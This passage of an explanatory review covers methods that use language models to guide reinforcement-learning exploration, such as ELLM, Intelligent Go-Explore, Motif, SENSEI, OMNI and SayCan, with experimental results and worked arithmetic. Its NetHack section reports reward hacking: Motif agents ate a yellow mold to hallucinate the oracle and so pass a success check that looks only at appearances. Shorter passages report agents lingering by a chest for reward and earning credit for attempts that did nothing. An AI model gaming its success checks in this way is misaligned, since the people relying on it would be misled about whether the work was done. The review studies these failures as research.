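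Almost a third of the rewarded goals were against common sense, about twice their share of the suggestions. This is partly because the agent can't reach impossible goals and seldom reaches those that are out of context, which raises the share of the other two kinds. But that alone would raise the share of goals against common sense only from 16.4% to about 20%. The rest of the increase probably comes from how the experiment counted success. The agent only had to attempt the action in front of the right object, so it could earn a reward for "mining" grass whether or not anything happened. Grass is easy to find and mining it takes no preparation, whereas to attack a skeleton the agent first has to get to one.

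The prompt also helped, since its two worked examples contained seven goals, including six of the ten good goals for which the agent earned rewards. Du and colleagues then tried a prompt with only two example goals and longer instructions, including one to use knowledge of Minecraft. The share of good suggestions fell to 34.1%, but the agent explored about as well as before. Bad suggestions seem to do little harm as long as the model also suggests good ones.

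To test whether the practice helped, Du and colleagues gave the agents seven tasks, such as making a wood sword or planting two plants in a row. Training the same network further worked poorly for every method, and agents often forgot even how to move around and interact with objects. Du and colleagues suspect that rewards in the new task were so much rarer that the network lowered the value it assigned to everything it had learned to do. They had more success when they trained a new agent and let the old one choose half of its exploratory actions. With this approach, ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks, though results varied widely between tasks and between runs.

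### Tidying a house

In Housekeep, a simulated robot has to put misplaced objects where people would keep them. Du and colleagues asked the language model yes/no questions here, such as whether to store a clean sock in a drawer, and ELLM accepted a goal if the model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no". The robot could only move forward, turn, look up or down, and pick up or place an object, so each goal took many steps to carry out.

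The experiment used four rooms with five misplaced objects each. The language model, an early version of InstructGPT, rejected between 87.6% and 94.0% of the wrong places, depending on the room. It was less reliable at accepting the right ones, with accuracies of 85.7%, 87.5%, 50% and 66.7%. Each room has only a few right places, so a single miss lowers the accuracy sharply.

Some of these errors are debatable. The makers of Housekeep built its answer key by asking many people where things belong. The model was marked wrong for accepting the living-room table as a place for a vase and for rejecting the living-room cabinet as a place for a pan. Du and colleagues attribute such cases to disagreement among people, which also affects the common-sense benchmarks discussed earlier.

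The accuracy of the suggestions affected training. ELLM produced more correct placements than the novelty methods in three of the four rooms, and many more in the first two, where the model's suggestions were most accurate.

### The missing pickaxe

A Crafter player needs a wood pickaxe to mine stone, and needs stone to make the tools for mining iron and eventually diamonds. Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe. If an agent made one by chance, the caption matched no suggested goal, so the agent got no reward to reinforce the action.

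A later goal could have made up for this if it had rewarded the agent only for actually obtaining stone, because the agent might eventually have learned to make the pickaxe first. Codex did suggest mining stone, sometimes when the agent had no pickaxe. But an attempt in front of the right object counted as success, so the agent could earn the reward by hitting a rock with its bare hands. When Du and colleagues later set mining stone as a task, all the pretraining methods failed until the experimenters added rewards for the intermediate steps.

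An omission is therefore much more harmful than a silly suggestion. A reward for mining grass wastes a few steps, while one missing goal can block everything that depends on it, and more training with the same suggestions doesn't help. A novelty bonus would at least reward the first pickaxe, and Du and colleagues propose adding one to ELLM. They also suggest telling the model what the agent has achieved, putting facts about the game into the prompt, or training the model further on the game. A current model is unlikely to overlook the wood pickaxe, because guides to Minecraft explain it, but it could still overlook an essential item in a game that nobody has written about.

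### Goal suggestion since ELLM

A stronger language model does not do much for ELLM by itself. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested ELLM with DeepSeek-V3, a much newer model than Codex, in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They used Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter, and asked the model for new goals only every 200 steps to save time. The score was a kind of average success rate over the game's 22 achievements. After five million steps, ELLM scored 28.4% and an agent without a language model scored 24.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Human experts score 50.5%. The agent without a language model presumably learned from the game's own rewards for achievements, so it needed suggestions less than the agents in the original experiment.

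Qi and colleagues got better results by having a language model write a program that turns the state of the game into a ranked list of goals. The model is queried again only to update the ranking every two million steps, and training ran about 20 times as fast as with ELLM. The method also blocks actions that don't fit the current goals. It scored 33.8%, and it was the only method compared whose agents found a diamond within five million steps. After ten million steps it scored 43.9%, compared with 35.3% without the ranking.

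An agent may lack the tools a goal requires, such as a pickaxe, which is a reason to have the language model state each goal's requirements. In *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026), a language model writes every goal as a short program that checks for success and lists the prerequisites. If the goal is a stone pickaxe and the agent has no stone, the program switches to the goal of mining stone. Mining stone requires a wood pickaxe, so the agent makes one first, and it earns a reward for each step. A new goal joins the collection only if another model approves it and the agent's success rate on it rises by at least five percentage points during a trial.

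In Craftax-Classic, the median success of these agents was six times that of earlier methods. But the language model had access to the game's source code, which shows that the pickaxe matters. The model was also much newer, while ELLM used stored suggestions from earlier work. A test in AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated household, is more relevant to common sense because the model received only the starting state. Bornemann and colleagues report a median success of 66.7% in that test, against 0% for ELLM.

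Even a sensible and feasible goal is a poor use of time if the agent has already mastered it or can't yet improve at it. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) therefore favours goals on which the agent's chance of success is changing. It estimates the size of the change as |Cₜ(g) − Cₜ₋ₙ(g)|, where Cₜ(g) is the current predicted chance of success on goal g and Cₜ₋ₙ(g) is an earlier prediction. A small language model makes the predictions, so practice with one plant, for example, also changes the estimate for similar plants. The test was a text game with 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible, such as growing a lion when there is no water for the plants at the bottom of its food chain. Of the methods that didn't rely on experts to sort the goals into groups, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success in every category.

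Such a measure still misses the value of a wood pickaxe, which lies in what the agent can do with it later. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, asked a language model before training which of 256 goals in Craftax would help with which others. They then gave each goal m the priority

S(m) = h(m) · [w(m) + α·D(m)],

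where h(m) reflects recent progress on the goal, w(m) is its own importance, D(m) is its estimated benefit to goals that the agent has not yet solved, and α sets the weight of that benefit. The method worked best when there was a single target, and made substantial progress on some targets where a priority based only on progress made little or none. When all 256 goals counted, the gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse whole skills.

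Later methods have also replaced comparing captions with a model that looks at the result. In *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to use websites this way. One model proposes tasks based on a site's name or screenshots, and another uses the last three screenshots and the agent's answer to decide whether the agent succeeded. The trained agent completed 33.0% of human-written tasks, compared with 22.6% for the best other open model.

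*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) used a similar method in three-dimensional video games. A Gemini model sets tasks that look achievable from the current state, then scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. In ASKA, a survival game absent from the agent's training, the agent at first succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it succeeded on all of them. The same model scored both the practice attempts and these results, so the agent may partly have learned to do whatever that model scores highly. A second test, in which people gave the agent instructions as it played, provides better evidence. After practice, the agent got much further in the game and built a shelter within an hour.

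When the agent is itself a language model, practice can help even without reward training. In *DAEDALUS* (2026), helper agents explore an environment and write solvable tasks with success criteria, and another agent attempts them to build a memory for later use. *RSIAgent* (2026) proposes practice tasks based on earlier outcomes, which is close to the feedback that Du and colleagues wanted to add to ELLM.

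The requirements for a good goal have changed little. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) states that a generated task must be valid, learnable by the current policy, and relevant to the skill the designers want. It also warns that existing checks do not establish whether a changing set of tasks stays in line with a fixed learning goal.

Diversity is no longer on that list, but language models seem weakest at it. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe of two or four ingredients. People gradually worked through the potions and then rehearsed the recipes they had found. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose the easy potions more often than people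 did, and most of the models were more likely to choose the same potion again. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B brewed more potions successfully than people during the game, but their scores dropped in a surprise test on all six. The pattern remained when the experimenters replaced the potions and ingredients with invented words, so it doesn't depend on what the model has learned about potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer to people, and newer models may be too. ELLM's rule of dropping achieved goals prevents this repetition, so designers should probably keep such a rule even when the model's suggestions are good.

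## Judging which states are promising

ELLM never rewarded making the wood pickaxe because its language model never suggested it. A designer can avoid this problem by having the model judge states after the agent has reached them. If the agent makes a pickaxe by chance, the model only has to recognise that the agent is now better off. This is usually easier than listing every useful goal in advance, and *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) is based on the principle that evaluating is often easier than generating. The drawback is that the model can't judge a state until the agent reaches it.

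### An archive of places to return to

An agent that explores at random tends to lose track of its discoveries. A robot searching a house for the fuse box might find a cellar door, wander off to the bathroom and never get back to the door. Go-Explore, a family of algorithms known for superhuman scores in hard Atari games, deals with this by keeping an archive of states. It picks a state from the archive, returns to it, explores from there, and adds any new states worth keeping. Returning is easy in a simulator, which can restore a saved state exactly.

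The original algorithm depends on rules that its designers wrote for each domain. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Intelligent Go-Explore*, replaced these rules with three queries to GPT-4:

| Step | Hand-written rule | Query to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a state to return to | Draw one at random, with odds that depend on, for example, how often the algorithm has drawn it before | Which state in this numbered list is the most promising? |
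| Explore from that state | Take random actions | Which action should come next, given those already tried here? |
| Update the archive | Keep a state if it passes a fixed test, such as a new location, or a known one reached with more keys | Is this state interestingly new compared with the archive? |

Suppose the task in a small grid world is to put a red key next to a yellow box. The archive may hold one state with the agent facing an empty corner and another with the agent carrying the red key. A rule based on visit counts treats the two alike if the agent has visited them equally often, while a language model can identify the second as closer to the goal. The prompt describes a promising state as one "likely to lead to a solution or more novel states". In larger environments the archive fills up quickly, so there the algorithm saves every state and then prompts the model to delete those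 that are outdated or fully explored.

Lu and colleagues compared Intelligent Go-Explore with other agents that used the same model and the same number of steps. These included ReAct, which has the model reason in writing before each action, and Reflexion, which also has it review its previous attempt. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Within 150 operations, Intelligent Go-Explore solved all 100 test problems and Reflexion solved 83% of them. Intelligent Go-Explore was also 70.8% faster on average than depth-first search, which follows each line of calculation to its end before trying another.

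The advantage was larger in longer tasks. BabyAI is a grid world with coloured keys, boxes and doors. On its hardest task, putting one object next to another, Intelligent Go-Explore succeeded in 84% of runs with a limit of 250 steps, compared with 48% for ReAct. A language model that other researchers had trained on the game for 1.5 million steps reached 4%. But Intelligent Go-Explore and ReAct tied at 64% on unlocking a door. When images replaced the text descriptions, Intelligent Go-Explore's success rate fell to 52% on the hardest task and 8% on unlocking a door.

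In Coin Collector, a text game set in a 40-room maze, the coin is 20 moves away and an episode lasts only 25 moves. Intelligent Go-Explore found the coin in 88% of runs, and none of the other agents found it. The model kept choosing rooms with untried exits and removing rooms whose exits it had used up. This is close to breadth-first search, so a simple hand-written rule would probably do well in this maze too, as long as it could also return to saved rooms.

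The other agents had no archive to return to, so these comparisons don't show how much the model's judgement of states contributed. Lu and colleagues tested that by removing one part of the method at a time. In the cooking task, a text game, the agent has to find a recipe, gather the ingredients and prepare the meal.

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI, hardest task | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 84% | 92% |
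| Random choice of state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| No filtering of the archive | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Random choice of action | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| No record of actions already tried | 33% | 72% | 72% |
| None of the three queries | 61% | 4% | 0% |
| Original Go-Explore, using visit counts | 38% | 4% | 0% |
| ReAct, for comparison | 82% | 48% | 56% |

In BabyAI and the cooking game, the model's choice of action mattered most. Choosing states at random instead of letting the model choose lowered the score by 36 points in BabyAI, which removed the whole lead over ReAct. In the cooking game the drop was only 16 points, which is within the noise for 25 runs, and the version with random choice still did better than ReAct, so the archive helped there even without good judgement about which state to pick. The original Go-Explore did badly, but it used a crude rule and random actions, and it normally runs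 for millions or billions of steps. The comparison therefore shows that the model saves steps and design work, but not that its judgement beats a carefully written rule.

An archive may help because language models explore poorly when they carry on from where they are. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on three kinds of task with a limited number of interactions. The models explored too little, and they often did significantly worse than simple rules that explore for a while and then exploit the best find. Allowing more interactions helped only slightly. Splitting the same number of interactions into several parallel runs did help, although in theory it should make no difference on these tasks. Periodically summarising the history also helped. Both methods keep the model from following one long history, and an archive does much the same.

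### Learning a reward from comparisons

Intelligent Go-Explore cost one or two dollars in queries per task, which is affordable for a few hundred steps but not for a billion. Klissarov and colleagues avoided this expense by collecting a language model's judgements in advance and training a small network to reproduce them. They used *NetHack*, which displays a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10% to 20% of its screens. These messages serve as captions, so they didn't need to write a captioner.

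The researchers recorded games played by an ordinary reinforcement learning agent at different stages of its training, and drew 500,000 pairs of screens from them. For each pair, they gave the message from each screen to Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and asked it to recall what it knew about *NetHack*, analyse both messages, and answer which was better or that neither was. In one example, the model chose a message about a staircase up and an orcish helmet over "It's solid stone." Its stated reason was that the staircase might allow the player to go deeper into the dungeon, but a staircase up leads to a shallower level.

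A network r then learns to give each message a score, its reward, that fits these answers. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that the model prefers the first message:

P(m₁ preferred to m₂) = e^r(m₁) / (e^r(m₁) + e^r(m₂)).

Elo ratings also turn differences in score into odds of winning. The training penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to Llama 2's answer. If the scores are 2 and 0, for example, the formula gives the first message a 0.88 probability of being preferred. The penalty is 0.13 if Llama 2 preferred the first message and 2.13 if it preferred the second. If it preferred neither, the penalty is the average of those two penalties, which is smallest when the scores are equal. Over many pairs, messages that Llama 2 usually prefers end up with high scores.

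The agent doesn't receive these scores directly. Its intrinsic reward for a message m is

r_int(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) is at least ε, and 0 otherwise,

where N(m) counts how often the message has appeared in the episode and ε is the median score. The threshold removes the lower half of the scores, which are noisy. The division means that a second opened door earns an eighth of the reward for the first, and a third earns one twenty-seventh. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning on this reward, either alone or added to the reward from the game.

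The Motif agent, trained only on Llama 2's preferences, achieved a higher *NetHack* score than an agent trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent hurried down the stairs, where there are points to collect, and died early because deeper levels have stronger monsters. The Motif agent fought more, gained experience and lived longer. An agent trained on both rewards did best. When Klissarov and colleagues gave every message the same reward, the agent did much worse, so the gain came from the preferences and not just from having messages to collect.

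Three other tasks gave a reward only for reaching a certain depth in the dungeon. Agents trained on the task reward alone never reached the third or fourth level, and neither did agents with random network distillation, the novelty method described earlier. Motif made good progress on both of these tasks, even without the task reward. On the task of reaching the second level, which is easier, the novelty method performed best in the end.

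Motif probably works well because the model's preferences favor states that lead to later progress. A novelty bonus rewards the agent when it sees a new room, while Motif rewards it earlier, when the door opens. Because the reward comes sooner after the action that caused it, the agent needs less trial and error to identify that action. In this respect the learned reward resembles an estimate of later rewards more than a description of the current state.

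Adding one sentence to Llama 2's prompt changed what the agent pursued. With a sentence favouring agents that maximise their gold, the resulting agent collected 106% more gold than one produced without such advice. A preference for combat raised kills by 150%, but a preference for going down the dungeon raised descents by only 17%.

### The hallucinated oracle

The hardest task was finding the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. Motif agents trained on both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time, yet almost never left the first level.

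The agent had found a way to cheat. It waited, sometimes for thousands of steps, until it met a monster called a yellow mold, then killed it and ate the corpse, which made the agent hallucinate. In *NetHack*, a hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent then approached a monster without attacking it and tried to stay alive until the monster happened to look like the oracle. This completed the task because the program that checks for success uses only the appearance of nearby characters.

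Agents trained on the task reward alone did not learn this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour can lead to cheating when added together. The loophole was in the task's test of success, and the language model's preferences gave the agent the survival skills to exploit it. Those preferences did not penalise the trick, because the reward network scores one message at a time and receives no information about what the agent is meant to find.

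The outcome also depended on the prompt's wording. The researchers wrote a second prompt with nearly the same meaning, which among other changes called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions". Agents trained with it went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. On the ordinary score task, the two prompts worked about equally well. When the researchers changed the test so that hallucinating agents could not pass, Motif with the first prompt still succeeded, though less often, so the agent could learn the intended solution even though cheating was easier.

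### From messages to images

Few environments print messages about what has just happened, so *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) applied Motif's method to images. An agent first explores with an older curiosity method and records images of what it sees. GPT-4 then picks the more interesting image from each of many pairs, and a network learns from these choices to turn an image into a reward.

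During the main exploration phase, the agent also learns a world model, which SENSEI trains to predict the reward for interestingness as well. The agent can then imagine walking to a key and estimate how interesting that would be before it takes a step, without another query to GPT-4. The exploration reward has two terms:

r = r_sem + β · r_dis.

Here r_sem is the predicted interestingness. The second term, r_dis, measures how much eight separately trained networks disagree about what will happen next, so it is high where the agent still has something to learn. The weight β is small until r_sem passes a high threshold, such as the 90th percentile of recent values, then increases. The agent therefore first goes to an interesting state and then tries actions whose results it can't predict, much as Go-Explore returns to a state and explores from there.

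Sancaktar and colleagues tested this in two small dungeons built from *NetHack* and in Robodesk, which simulates a robot arm at a desk with buttons, blocks and a drawer. In the dungeons, SENSEI's agent picked up keys and opened locked doors more often than an agent driven by disagreement alone. In Robodesk, it handled most of the objects more often than the disagreement-driven agent, which mostly stretched its arm. Each Robodesk result is an average over only three runs. When the researchers later set the dungeon tasks as goals, an agent that started with SENSEI's world model learned them faster than one that started with the disagreement-driven agent's model or from scratch.

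The second term was essential. In one dungeon, the agent has to take a key to a chest and open it, which ends the episode. When Sancaktar and colleagues rewarded only interestingness, the agent often reached the chest with the key and then stayed beside it. Suppose that standing there earns a reward of 0.5 per step and that 600 steps remain. The agent can collect another 300 by waiting, but nothing more once it opens the chest. GPT-4 correctly rated being beside a chest with a key as a promising position. The mistake was to reward the agent for every step it spent there, when the position's value lies in what the agent does next.

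Motif has the same weakness, and only the division by N(m)³ limits it. Without the division, agents got stuck in endless loops around armour and weapons. Llama 2 favours such objects because a player normally picks them up to get stronger, but the score task has no action for picking them up, so this value prior is useless to the agent.

Images also caused errors. In Robodesk, the researchers asked GPT-4 to compare each pair twice, with pictures from two camera angles, and kept only the 69.7% of the 200,000 pairs for which its answers agreed. When they replaced GPT-4 with a hand-written judge that had access to the simulator's data, the agents handled objects more often, so better judgement would improve the method. These were GPT-4 models from spring 2024, and current models probably make fewer such mistakes. In the dungeons, GPT-4 sometimes mistook the staircase at the entrance for the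 one at the exit. The researchers solved this by painting over the entrance to look like ordinary floor.

### Do models know what is interesting?

Intelligent Go-Explore and SENSEI both rely on a claim from *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) that a model trained on human writing has already absorbed human notions of interestingness, because people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring. Novelty bonuses and other formulas fail to capture these notions. For example, a robot that seeks tasks it can still improve at may keep rearranging the cutlery forever.

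OMNI applies the idea to the choice of training tasks. Like MAGELLAN, it favours tasks on which the agent is making progress, but it also uses a language model to sort tasks into interesting and boring. It multiplies the chance of training on a boring task by 0.001. In a version of Crafter without hunger or enemies, Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. The boring tasks were repetitions, such as collecting seven pieces of wood. When GPT-3 sorted the tasks, the agent learned 14 of the interesting ones, compared with 9 using learning progress alone and 3 when choosing tasks at random. Perfectly accurate sorting did hardly any better than GPT-3.

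This result supports a narrower claim than the one about human notions. The researchers decided which tasks were boring, and the prompt included worked examples of the choice. GPT-3 had to recognise repetition, and in further tests it also recognised combined tasks and the same task in different words. None of these tests used human ratings of the tasks. In another experiment, set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposed the tasks itself, and the agent learned 13 of them, compared with 2 when the tasks were random. But the random tasks could require up to ten conditions in sequence, and most were too hard. GPT-4's advantage may have come mainly from proposing feasible tasks.

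The story habits described earlier could also mislead a model that rates states. If a robot looking for the fuse box opens a cupboard and sees a locked diary and a plain grey panel, the model could easily rate the diary as more promising.

There are some signs of this in *NetHack*. When the prompt told Llama 2 to prefer agents that go down the dungeon, one of the messages that rose most in its ranking was "You are lucky! Full moon tonight." The message sounds like an omen but doesn't bring the player any closer to the stairs. It did no harm, because nothing the agent does can make it appear. Klissarov and colleagues also noticed a general bias towards longer messages, yet "It's a wall." was among the messages with the highest rewards. Appearances mattered in SENSEI's dungeons too. GPT-4 sometimes refused to judge pictures of the original character, whose horned helmet may have looked demonic,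 so the researchers replaced the character with a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt.

The judgements also reflect whether behaviour is decent. Each *NetHack* player starts with a pet, and killing it earns points. Agents trained on the score killed their pet 99.4% of the time, while those trained on Llama 2's preferences did so 33.4% of the time, with large differences between runs. Messages about kicking a kitten were among the least preferred. The preference-trained agents still got higher scores, so favouring decent behaviour in this game reduced their scores little, if at all.

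Other results suggest that the judgements follow progress. Agents trained on Llama 2's preferences beat the score-trained agents, which they could not have done if those preferences had mainly tracked drama. *sensei icml rebuttal*, a page of further results for SENSEI, shows the learned reward in a Pokémon game falling during a battle as poison weakens the player's creature, and peaking after a victory. Being poisoned is at least as dramatic as being healthy, so the reward seems to reflect how well the player is doing. BabyAI has no story, only coloured objects on a grid, and the model's choice of state still raised success from 48% to 84%.

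Most of this evidence comes from games, though, and game designers use the same conventions as storytellers. Chests usually contain something valuable, and hidden doors lead somewhere. A model that had learned only what matters in stories would therefore do well in *NetHack*. None of these experiments used an environment that breaks these conventions, for example one where chests are always empty and the exit looks like every other stretch of wall. Robodesk is a partial exception, since a desk with a drawer and some blocks doesn't much resemble a story. After GPT-4 wrote its own account of what would be useful to explore there, the agent handled objects about as often as it did with the researchers' list. But the researchers had made the comparisons easier by using their hand-written judge to select pairs with a clear contrast.

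The model's judgement probably depends on the question in the prompt. Intelligent Go-Explore asks whether a state is relevant to the task or could be a stepping stone, which should count against the diary. SENSEI and OMNI train agents before anyone has chosen a final task, so they can only ask about interest and usefulness in general. Zhang and colleagues expect any such judge to develop faults once an algorithm optimises against it, and suggest correcting it with human ratings. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adds a second check, in which a model compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is really new. This should catch repetition, but a model that overrates diaries would probably approve the first diary in both checks.

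The harm from a biased judge also depends on whether it ranks states or removes them. The agent can still explore an underrated state later if it stays in the archive, but a deleted state is lost unless the agent happens to reach it again. Lu and colleagues give the example of a model that never rates purple states as interesting, so its agent would never explore them, though they saw no such bias in their tests. A cautious designer could let the model rank states but not delete them. In BabyAI, that would have increased the archive from 26 states to about 200 and lowered the success rate from 84% to 64%.

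## Weighting the agent's choice of action

ELLM and Motif turn a language model's judgements into rewards, so the agent needs a lot of training before those judgements change what it does. A designer can also apply them when the agent chooses an action, by making the actions the model rates highly more probable. This affects the agent from its first step. But the judgements don't account for what a particular robot can do or what a particular game rewards, so most methods of this kind combine them with something learned from the environment.

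### Useful and possible actions

SayCan, a robot system from Google, was an early example. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe a person who has spilled a drink and asks for help. A language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if there is none in the room and the robot couldn't use one. SayCan therefore limits the choice to short skills that the robot has learned, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can, and gives each skill a score:

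score = P(the skill is a useful next step) × P(the skill succeeds from here).

PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, estimates a skill's usefulness based on how probable the skill's description is as the next line of a written plan. A separate network estimates the skill's probability of success using the camera image. Ahn and colleagues trained this network by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so that the expected reward equals the probability of success. If a failed skill makes no progress, the product of the two estimates is proportional to the probability that the skill brings the robot closer to finishing the task.

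In this invented example, someone has spilled tea. PaLM gives "pick up the sponge" a usefulness of 0.6 and "pick up the paper towels" 0.3. But the sponge has fallen behind the bin, so the robot has only a 0.1 chance of picking it up, compared with 0.8 for the towels on the counter. The sponge scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the towels score 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the robot takes the towels, even though a sponge is generally the more sensible choice. It then adds that step to the plan and scores all the skills again, repeating this until "done" has the highest score.

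The rule can also favour easy actions that hardly help. If driving to the table always works, it needs a usefulness of only 0.07 to outscore the sponge.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, with three human raters judging each result. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of the instructions and carried out 74% successfully. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. When the researchers removed the success estimates and followed PaLM alone, correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. The difference was largest for 11 instructions that started from different stages of completion, where the right next step depended on the situation as much as on the request. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly, compared with 18% for PaLM alone. The language model was also necessary, since the robot failed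 every time when the researchers gave the whole instruction directly to the network that controlled it.

About 65% of SayCan's errors came from the language model, PaLM, and 35% from the success estimates. In long tasks, PaLM often chose "done" too early, for example after the robot had brought one of two objects. The robot could also fail to carry out a correct sequence of skills. With added skills for using a drawer, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly but completed only a third of them.

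### After SayCan

Most robotics research has since moved to vision-language-action models, which are trained on images and text and then trained further to output a robot's movements. *CT-VAM* (2026) describes a shift away from using language models to supply planning priors or decisions, and towards a single policy that handles images, instructions and actions together. According to *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), one such model, π0.5, learned from several kinds of robot and from the Web, and can carry out long tasks in homes it has never seen. The common-sense prior is now in the same weights that control the robot, so a designer can no longer read off a usefulness score and multiply it by another score.

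Many systems still separate deciding from moving. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* offers a vision-language-action model for motor control and a separate reasoning model for planning. *τ0-VLA* (2026) proposes subtasks and evaluates them with a world model, much as SayCan checks whether a skill will work. General-purpose language models have also become much better at controlling robots, at least in simulation. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to the BEHAVIOR challenge, a contest in simulated housework, that used a policy based on π0.5 for most tasks. The entry gave 14 tasks to an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, which could solve some that the learned policy could not.

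### The language model as one source of evidence

SayCan combines two particular estimates, but the same idea works for other kinds of evidence. LAMPP, the method in which Li and colleagues asked GPT-3 how plausible it is that a room contains an object, treats the answer as a prior in Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) ∝ p(y) · p(x | y).

Here y is something the agent is trying to infer, such as whether a television is nearby, and x is what its camera shows. The language model supplies p(y), and a model of the camera's evidence supplies p(x | y).

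Suppose a camera is four times as likely to report a television when one is present as when one isn't. If the prior probability of a television is 0.7 in a living room and 0.02 in a bathroom, a detection raises it to about 90% in the living room but only 8% in the bathroom. An agent that acts on these probabilities will stop searching in the living room but treat the detection in the bathroom as a probable mistake.

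Li and colleagues tested the method in simulated homes, where an agent had to find objects such as beds and televisions. It had a map showing the type of each room but not the objects inside. The agent went first to the room where the object was most plausible according to GPT-3's prior, and it used the prior and its camera to decide whether it had found the object. The average success rate across object types was 66.5%, compared with 52.7% for the original navigation agent. The improvement was 33 percentage points for televisions, which tend to be in particular rooms, and zero for plants, which can be anywhere. When the researchers gave every type of room the same prior, the success rate was 52.1%, so the gain came from the information about homes in GPT-3's prior.

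In another version, GPT-3 chose the order of the rooms but the camera alone determined when to stop, and success was 61.2%. Relying too much on the language model can do more harm. In a separate test on labelling objects in photographs, letting GPT-3 correct the labels directly lowered the average overlap with the true labels from 47.8% to 37.5%. Combining the probabilities instead raised it slightly, to 48.3%, because GPT-3's information about rooms helped tell shower curtains from window curtains while leaving most other labels unchanged.

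LAMPP barely helped a program identify the steps in instructional videos, such as adding an egg to pancake batter. GPT-3 estimated which step was likely to follow which. Even when the program had no other information about the order, the share of actual steps it identified rose only from 44.4% to 45.7%. In a second test, where the training videos left out some common sequences, it rose from 37.6% to 38.1%. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to put the steps in the order the prompt listed them, and they could not fix this with more than 20 prompts. This resembles the position bias in forced choices, and it is easy to miss because the resulting probabilities look like any others.

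### Holding a policy close to the prior

SayCan can reject a suggestion that the robot is unable to carry out, but it doesn't learn whether PaLM's idea of a useful step was right. A reinforcement learning agent can learn this from rewards. For each action a in state s, it estimates the total discounted reward that will follow, written Q(s, a). The agent can then combine Q with a language model's prior p(a|s):

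π(a|s) = p(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. The positive number β sets how much the agent trusts the prior. A very large β leaves the policy almost equal to the prior, while a β close to zero makes the agent choose the action with the highest Q among those the prior allows.

Suppose an agent is looking for cups in the kitchen of the woman who keeps hers in the oven. The language model gives the cupboard a prior of 0.9 and the oven 0.1. From experience, the agent has learned Q-values of 0 for the cupboard and 1 for the oven.

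| β | Cupboard: prior × exp(Q/β) | Oven: prior × exp(Q/β) | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.90 | 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74 | cupboard 55%, oven 45% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.90 | 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.46 | cupboard 14%, oven 86% |

With β at 0.5, the agent still slightly prefers the cupboard, although it has learned that the oven is better. With β at 0.25, the same experience outweighs the prior. A prior of 9 to 1 is worth β · ln 9 in reward, or about 2.2β. That is 1.1 when β is 0.5, which is more than the oven's advantage of 1, and 0.55 when β is 0.25, which is less.

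The formula is the solution to an optimisation problem. The agent maximises its expected Q minus a penalty for departing from the prior:

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − β Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a)/p(a)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policy equals the prior and positive otherwise. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total, so Q(a) − β ln(π(a)/p(a)) must be the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives the formula above. SayCan's score has the same form, with β equal to 1 and the logarithm of the success probability in place of Q, but SayCan always takes the highest-scoring action.

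Early in training, Q is roughly equal for all actions, so the agent mostly follows the prior. As the agent learns, the differences in Q grow and can outweigh the prior. But if the prior gives an action a probability of exactly zero, no value of Q can make the agent choose it, which is the same problem as with the missing pickaxe.

### Learning text games from fewer examples

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2024) used this formula to train agents in text games. At each step, Qwen-1.5, an open language model, suggests five actions, and the agent picks one with probability proportional to exp(Q/β). The prior affects the choice because actions to which the model gives higher probability are suggested more often. As the number of suggestions grows, the agent's choices approach those of the exact formula.

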